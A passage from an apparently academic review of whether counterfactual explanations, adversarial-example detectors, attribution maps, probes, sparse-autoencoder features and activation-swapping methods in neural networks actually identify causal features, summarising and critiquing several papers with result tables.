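| Sum of the absolute changes | −7.1 | 0 |

Attackers often limit the largest change to any single input, which spreads the perturbation over all the inputs. Wachter and colleagues prefer to minimize a weighted sum of the changes, because this alters few inputs and so gives a short explanation. Here it would alter only the strong input, but would set it to −6.1, a value that never occurs in the data, where that input is always 1 or −1.

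All three rows correctly describe changes that would alter the output, so a counterfactual explanation identifies causes of the output. But the rows would be the same whether the weak inputs recorded an animal's fur or the photographer's camera. Neither objective contains information about how the label arises, so the search does not favour causal features over spurious ones.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a portrait that a classifier labels "not smiling". One counterfactual changes the label by making a watermark more opaque. The paper calls this counterfactual "false" because it leaves the causal feature, the mouth, unchanged. But if the classifier relies on the watermark, the explanation is faithful to the classifier and provides a useful warning.

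Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals seem informative for loans but not for photographs because of what the inputs mean to people. A loan applicant understands a change in income, but a change in one pixel means nothing to a person. Changing fewer inputs does not solve the problem. Attacks that alter a single pixel often succeed, but seeing which pixel changed does not tell a person why the model's answer changed.

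### Misclassification as the difference

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the two differ because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. For example, a digit classifier that never makes a mistake has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. If it is given a 3, the counterfactual is the nearest image that it would classify as a 9, and that image will be a picture of a 9.

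Freiesleben also notes that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different answer, while an attacker needs only one that is near enough. This difference matters when counterfactuals are used to identify causes. If a higher salary alone would get an applicant the loan, changing both salary and gender would also change the decision, but an explanation that cited both would wrongly suggest that gender played a part.

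Neither objective includes the true label, so whether the search finds a correctly or incorrectly classified image depends on the data. Real photographs of different classes are usually far apart, so the nearest image that the model classifies differently tends to be a barely altered copy that people would still label as before. If a model resists small perturbations, the search has to make larger changes, which are more likely to visibly change the class. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the model is adversarially robust.

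Freiesleben suggests that a causal model could define misclassification without a human label, and proposes viewing adversarial examples as small changes to "causally irrelevant features" that unjustly influence the prediction. This would make the claim that attacks exploit non-causal features true by definition, but it would exclude an attack that gives a cat the fine fur texture of a dog. Freiesleben's other wording, a change that "violates the causal structure", fits that attack better, because cats do not grow dog fur. Both definitions require a causal model, which Freiesleben says is extremely difficult to obtain and may be the wrong kind of description for pixels.

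### Steering the search away from spurious factors

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes adversarial counterfactuals from causal ones, which are based on a structural causal model. Nobody has such a model for ordinary photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to infer the part of the causal model they need.

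Their method, CECAS, starts with PGD aimed at a chosen class, such as "smiling". A diffusion model cleans each altered image before the classifier labels it, which removes noise-like patterns. A separate autoencoder splits the classifier's internal representation into causal factors and spurious factors s, and an auxiliary classifier g learns to predict the label from s. The search then minimises

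L(F(x′), y′) + α · L_S(g(s), g(s′))

where F is the classifier together with the diffusion model, y′ is the desired class and s′ are the spurious factors of the altered image. The second term penalises changes to spurious factors that help predict the label. A final step restores the original pixels wherever the method judges that no change was needed.

Qiao and colleagues compared CECAS with two earlier methods that use diffusion models, ACE and DiME. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's answer and how many attributes other than the intended one changed on average. The results are for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ.

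| Portraits and attribute | Answer changed: CECAS | ACE | DiME | Other attributes changed: CECAS | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 99.7% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 2.29 | 2.05 | 1.99 |
| CelebA, gender | 97.2% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 4.53 | 5.44 | 4.91 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.9% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.52 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.2% | 63.5% | 94.6% | 5.33 | 5.73 | 4.00 |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 99.95% | 26.8% | 98.5% | 8.30 | 9.66 | 7.55 |

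CECAS changed the classifier's answer most often in all five tests. The measure closest to its causal aim is how few other attributes it changed, and it did best on that in only two tests. Some individual images do show the intended effect. When ACE made young women look older, it gave some of them dark patches on the chin, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age among men. CECAS mostly avoided these patches.

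Nobody has to list the spurious factors, but the method depends on the autoencoder finding them. Qiao and colleagues adopt Zhang and colleagues' causal graph, in which the spurious factors are independent of the label. If that were true, g would have nothing to learn, and the penalty would have no useful effect. The independence fails in the portraits, where beards predict age. The autoencoder also selects causal factors by maximising their influence on the label, so it could easily class a grass background as a cause of "cow".

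As the penalty weight α increased, CECAS changed the classifier's answer less often. Qiao and colleagues conclude that many of the easier changes had relied on spurious shortcuts. But any extra restriction makes the search harder, so testing this conclusion requires a comparison with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen factors.

Avoiding changes to spurious factors can also make an explanation less faithful to the classifier. If a classifier judges age by beards, an explanation that leaves beards unchanged will not reveal this. Qiao and colleagues accept that a model may rely on spurious factors, but say that altering them rarely gives useful advice. CECAS is therefore better suited to showing what a change of class could look like than to auditing a classifier for shortcuts.

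### Masking the pixels with the highest scores

Explanations might also help detect attacks if a model reaches its answer differently on an attacked image. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) hypothesise that attacks work through a small number of pixels with high attribution scores. They computed integrated gradients for the predicted class, blacked out the highest-scoring pixels and checked whether the label changed.

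| Images | Amount masked | Clean: label changed | One-step gradient attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Top 20% of attributions | 19% | 72% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| ImageNet photographs | Top 0.4% of pixels | 33% | 71–76% | 71% | 97% | 95% |

They also tested visible patches that make a network label images as a banana, a toaster or a baseball. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label on 98% to 99.7% of the images where a patch had fooled the network. In the examples shown, most of the masked pixels lay on the patch, so in these cases the map located the cause of the wrong label.

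The case is weaker for faint perturbations, which usually cover the whole image. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also seeks a very small perturbation. Their images may lie so close to the boundary that almost any change to them alters the label. This would explain why they were the most sensitive to masking on ImageNet, but not why the Carlini–Wagner images were the least sensitive on digits. Masking the same number of random pixels would help show whether the choice of pixels mattered, but Jha and colleagues do not report such a test.

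Blacking out a pixel removes part of the object along with the perturbation. Researchers who have the clean image could instead restore the original values of the highest-scoring pixels. If the original label returned, they would know that the perturbation at those pixels was necessary for the error.

As a detector, the method would raise many false alarms, since a third of clean photographs changed label at the same setting. Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the masking would have to fool both the classifier and the attribution check, but they did not test any attacks designed to do this.

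### Removing filters instead of pixels

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, looks for signs of an attack inside the network. (The name resembles that of CausalAdv, Zhang and colleagues' training method, but the two are unrelated.) The last convolutional layer of an image classifier contains many filters, each of which responds to some pattern. Debbi removes one filter at a time and measures the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

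effect = P − P′

where P is the probability with all filters in place and P′ is the probability without that filter. Debbi calls a filter causal if its effect is positive. Each class also has a prototype, the image that the network assigns to it most confidently. The main test on ImageNet compares an image's filter effects with those of every prototype. It flags the image as attacked if the predicted class is not among the five best matches. On CIFAR-10, it flags an image whose correlation with its predicted class's prototype is below 0.5.

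The table gives results for attacks that aimed at a specific wrong class. The basic iterative method is a close relative of PGD.

| Images | ImageNet: attack succeeded | ImageNet: flagged | CIFAR-10: attack succeeded | CIFAR-10: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 91.4% | 91.4% | 9.8% | 84.6% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 85.8% | 7.1% | 86.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 93.2% | 100% | 6.1% | 88.4% |
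| Carlini–Wagner | 33.2% | 66.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Clean images | – | 29.8% | – | 10.1% |

The detection rates include attacks that failed. On CIFAR-10, fewer than one in ten of these attacks succeeded, yet the detector flagged more than eight in ten of the images. The detector may be responding to the perturbation, which could change each pixel by up to 24/255, rather than to whatever makes an attack succeed.

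False alarms are a practical problem here too. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were attacked, a detector with these ImageNet rates would catch at most the 100 attacked ones and wrongly flag about 2,950 clean ones. Another of Debbi's tests requires an image to share its most influential filters with the prototype. Only 1,400 of 6,000 clean photographs passed one version of it.

The perfect score against the basic iterative method may simply reflect how confident the attack makes the network. Debbi found that no filter had any effect on these images and concluded that they lacked causal features, but extreme confidence would produce the same result. If the log-odds of the predicted class are 20, removing a filter that contributes 5 lowers the probability by only about 0.0000003. Measuring the change in log-odds would show whether the filters really had no influence.

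Debbi reports no attack aimed at the detector. An attacker who knew the method could add a term to the loss that keeps the filter effects close to those of the target class's prototype. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed with generative classifiers that attacks designed for a particular defence can be far more effective than standard ones.

Debbi also equates causal filters with robust features and non-causal filters with what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. But a filter that responds to grass would count as causal if it raised the probability of "cow".

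### Instrumental variables

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, use "causal features" in another sense. Their method comes from economics, where it can be used to estimate how education affects earnings even though family background may influence both. Living near a college can serve as an instrument if it affects how long people study but has no other connection with their earnings. If so, and if people near a college study half a year longer on average and earn 4% more, a full year of study raises earnings by about 8%.

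For an attacked image, Kim and colleagues choose these counterparts:

- The treatment T, like education, is the network's internal representation of the attacked image.
- The instrument Z, like living near a college, is the difference between the representations of the attacked and clean images.
- The outcome is a set of internal features that lead to the correct prediction despite the attack. They call these the causal features.

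They estimate the outcome with a small network h while a second network g tries to expose its errors:

minimise over h, maximise over g: E[ error(h) · g(Z) ]

If h has captured the effect of the treatment, its remaining error should be unrelated to the instrument. The network g is trained to find the function of the instrument that best reveals any relation between the two.

The instrument, Z, is questionable because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the label, so Z may depend on the same hidden factors that the method is supposed to exclude. Kim and colleagues passed Z alone through the rest of the network and took the resulting 0% accuracy as evidence that Z has no direct connection with the outcome. But an input with no information about the label should give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 0% suggests that Z consistently points away from the correct class.

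The features do help with robustness. Kim and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that pulls the representations of attacked images towards these features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points across five defences and three network architectures on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 46.2%.

This shows that the features help keep the prediction correct, not that they are causally tied to the object. They are defined in terms of the correct label and the network's behaviour under attack, so a representation of grass that still indicated "cow" after an attack could be one of them.

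### Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

An attacker can also target the explanation. Jha and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), in which Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou constructed pairs of images that look the same and receive the same predicted label but have different attribution maps. Their search resembles an ordinary attack, except that it keeps the prediction fixed and maximises the change in the map.

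A simple function shows how this can happen:

f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100 · x₂)

The output stays within 0.01 of x₁ whatever the value of x₂. At x₂ = 0, however, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, so a gradient map marks them as equally important. Raising x₂ to 0.016 lowers its gradient to about zero, and raising it to 0.031 lowers the gradient to about −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give x₂ a score between 0 and 0.01 over the same range, so this method is much more stable here.

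An unstable map can still be faithful, because the gradient is correct at each point. But it is a mistake to read the map as a claim about the picture as a person sees it, such as "the model recognised the cat by its ears". If an invisible change moves the highlight from the ears to the sofa while the prediction stays the same, neither map is enough to support that claim.

Such instability is also a reason not to assume that a map shows causal features. The invisible change does not alter the cat or how its ears came to be in the picture, so a map that tracked this connection would stay the same. Computing maps for several slightly altered copies of the picture can reveal the instability, but agreement between the maps does not establish that the highlighted features are causal, because a model that always relies on the sofa could also have a stable map.

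## Whether explanations built from internal features find causes

Some explanation methods, unlike attribution maps, name the features they find in a network's internal activations, for example "striped" or "plural". In principle, these names could describe patterns too faint to recognise in a map. But a network may contain a feature without using it to produce its output.

### Probes and concept vectors

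A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a picture contains a horse, from a network's activations. For activations z, it answers yes if

v · z + b > 0

The weights v give the direction that the probe associates with the concept, known as a concept activation vector.

A probe can detect a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural and another whether it is female, and the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero. A probe can read the gender perfectly, but changing that neuron never alters the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore removes the information about a property from the activations and measures how much the network's performance drops. Probing can even seem to work on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that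 probing a language model with random weights gave highly significant "explanations" of how it classifies sentiment.

A probe may also detect something other than the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with a ResNet-50 image classifier and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures without the object that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other pictures without the object. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. Yet the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the objects, compared with 81% for the first ones. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between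 the probes for sinks and toilets.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. But the second probe was trained on pictures selected using the first, so it is partly a copy of the first, as in Wallace's experiments with mislabelled images. It can pick up good features as well as spurious ones. If the first probe responds to a cow because of its legs, the second may learn to detect legs, which horses also have.

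A test with changed backgrounds gives better evidence. The table shows accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with random backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%.

| Probe | Ordinary pictures | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Standard, with the same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Outline, with the same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

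The standard probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation. The one for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly detecting sky. But even the best probe reached only 60.7% with random backgrounds, so the edited pictures may have been difficult for other reasons too.

A misaligned probe also affects TCAV, which measures how often moving the activations in a concept's direction raises the prediction for a class. In the same network, moving along the "dog" direction raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, versus about 50% for most other classes. This is evidence about what causes the output, but if a "horse" direction also encodes pasture, a high TCAV score does not show whether the network uses the horse or the pasture.

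### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, the tool Gorton and Lewis used to estimate superposition, learns its own features, each a direction in a layer's activations, whereas a probe needs a concept chosen in advance. Researchers usually name each feature after the inputs that activate it most, so the name describes when the feature is active but not what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features named after an AI's disclaimers about itself. When they steered one language model with these features, it switched to a contemplative voice instead of giving such disclaimers.

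A learned direction can match a real feature almost perfectly but never activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested 22 near-perfect matches in a toy network whose features were known. Two never activated in a well-trained autoencoder, and 17 never did in a poor one. One cause is that superposition can store two features in opposite directions. A direction learned for one feature then also matches the other, apart from its sign, but stays at zero when the other is present. Removing its activity in that case does nothing, although forcing its activity up still changes the output.

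Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used both kinds of intervention to check attribution scores. They split one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into 32,768 features. They trained two probes to judge from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to compute attribution scores for the probes' outputs, measured from an average baseline.

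For the ground truth, they changed the features inside GPT-2 itself, either setting a feature to zero (ablation) or raising it (steering). They measured the effect on

score of "wonderful" − score of "awful"

where the scores indicate how strongly GPT-2 favours each word as the next one. The table gives the rank correlation between attribution scores and steering effects across the 116 features. The "size" column ignores signs and the "direction" column includes them. Asterisks mark results that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

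| Probe | Method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three attribution methods are mathematically identical for a linear probe. For the neural network, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more closely than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found causes. None of the significant results survived correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random sets of 20 features.

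Attribution did better when the researchers knew what had changed in a sentence. After they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest this is because a deletion makes small changes to many features. Another possible reason is that the scores are calculated on the edited sentence, where the deleted word's features may no longer be active.

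Scores for individual sentences also predicted the direction of ablation effects better than scores averaged over many sentences. Among active features, the individual scores correlated only weakly with the effects (0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network), so most of their advantage comes from the averaged scores' negative correlations (−0.311 and −0.438). The averaged scores predicted the size of the effects at least as well as the individual ones.

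The study compares SHAP explanations of a probe with interventions on a language model, GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so the low correlations in that case show that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, and cannot be due to errors in calculating the scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to find out whether the scores reveal anything about the language model. The results are a reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the network, but they do not show that SHAP misdescribes the model it is applied to.

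### Swapping activations

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replace some of the base's activations with the source's. They then check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. For example, the algorithm might add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the ones digits to get 91. In the sum of 18 and 11, the carry is 0. If researchers put that 0 in place of the 1 in the first sum, the algorithm gives 81, and the network should too when the corresponding activations are swapped.

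The carry may be spread across several neurons, so distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction in the activations where swapping values between inputs gives the desired outputs. An adversarial attack searches for pixel changes in a similar way, and both can succeed by putting the network into a state it would not normally reach.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three activations and then an output:

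h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs its input x, which passes through the third neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This happens because the swap uses the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

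Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires choosing between two names. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas swapping all of the layer's activations slightly increased it.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that cannot affect the output and checking whether the swap still works. In the toy network, even the third neuron fails this test, keeping only 20% of its effect. In GPT-2, swapping along the direction changed the chosen name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

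### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can also mislead by joining two directions that are both active in normal use. The discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property, and the steering direction controls the output. The paper's main example is a false grammar rule in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

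Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and plays no part in choosing the verb. The second leads to "is" when negative and "are" when positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so both lead to "is". The search can learn a swap of the form

new state = base + (source's gender − base's gender) × (1, 1)

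With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the difference in gender is 2. The swap adds 2 to both numbers, giving (1, 1), and the network continues with "are". Reversing the roles gives (−1, −3), and the verb remains "is". Gender seems to control the verb, although only the swap connects them.

The usual alignment search allows only rotations, so it must detect and change the state along the same direction. In this example, a rotation could raise the second number to at most 0, which is on the boundary. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible search that can detect a difference along one direction and change the state along another.

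They prove that such a swap exists for any property and any output behaviour with suitable directions, provided the inputs are separated clearly enough. The proof also requires that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on unaltered inputs, a condition the theorem omits. The example fails this condition because swapping one sentence about a woman into another changes nothing, so the verb remains "is" where the false rule requires "are". A network that adds correctly meets the condition in the carrying task.

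The flexible search found swaps with strong effects on both the verb task in the language model Pythia-1B and two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The addition result is more troubling because a network could plausibly use a carry. An earlier benchmark had proposed the carry as a real feature, but searches limited to rotations had failed to find it.

Several checks suggest that the carry found by the flexible search is a parasite feature. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the right verbs. Removing the two dimensions the search found lowered Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The search could also make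 the supposed carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible method of addition uses such carries.

The removal test is inconclusive because networks can compensate for missing parts. Llama may also represent a real carry in a form that no linear search can find.

In another task, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The search used the subject's category, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama answered positive or negative. On average, the swap raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other by a factor of 37.

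### From the output to the truth

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing a feature tests whether the network's behaviour depends on some information, while swapping it tests whether that information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The supposed carry passed the swapping test, but removing it had little effect. Using both tests therefore gives better evidence about what causes the output than using either alone, and much better evidence than a probe's accuracy.

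In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth and found that even a successful intervention may provide little information about the label. They instructed the language model Gemma 2 9B to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements. They then made two rankings of sparse-autoencoder features, one by how closely each feature matched the probe and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to it.

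Removing 16 features that ranked high for both probe match and sensitivity changed 13.0% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for probe match changed 6.1%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1.0%. The first group should have a larger effect, since it was chosen partly for sensitivity. The small effect of the second group shows that matching a probe is a poor way to identify the features the model uses.

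On 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features therefore influenced whether the model output "True", but removing them did not raise its accuracy, which was 40% beforehand.

The same gap exists for images, including in Debbi's experiments with removing filters. If removing an internal grass feature lowers a classifier's score for "cow", the feature is a cause of the output, but the result does not show whether grass is a causal feature of cows.
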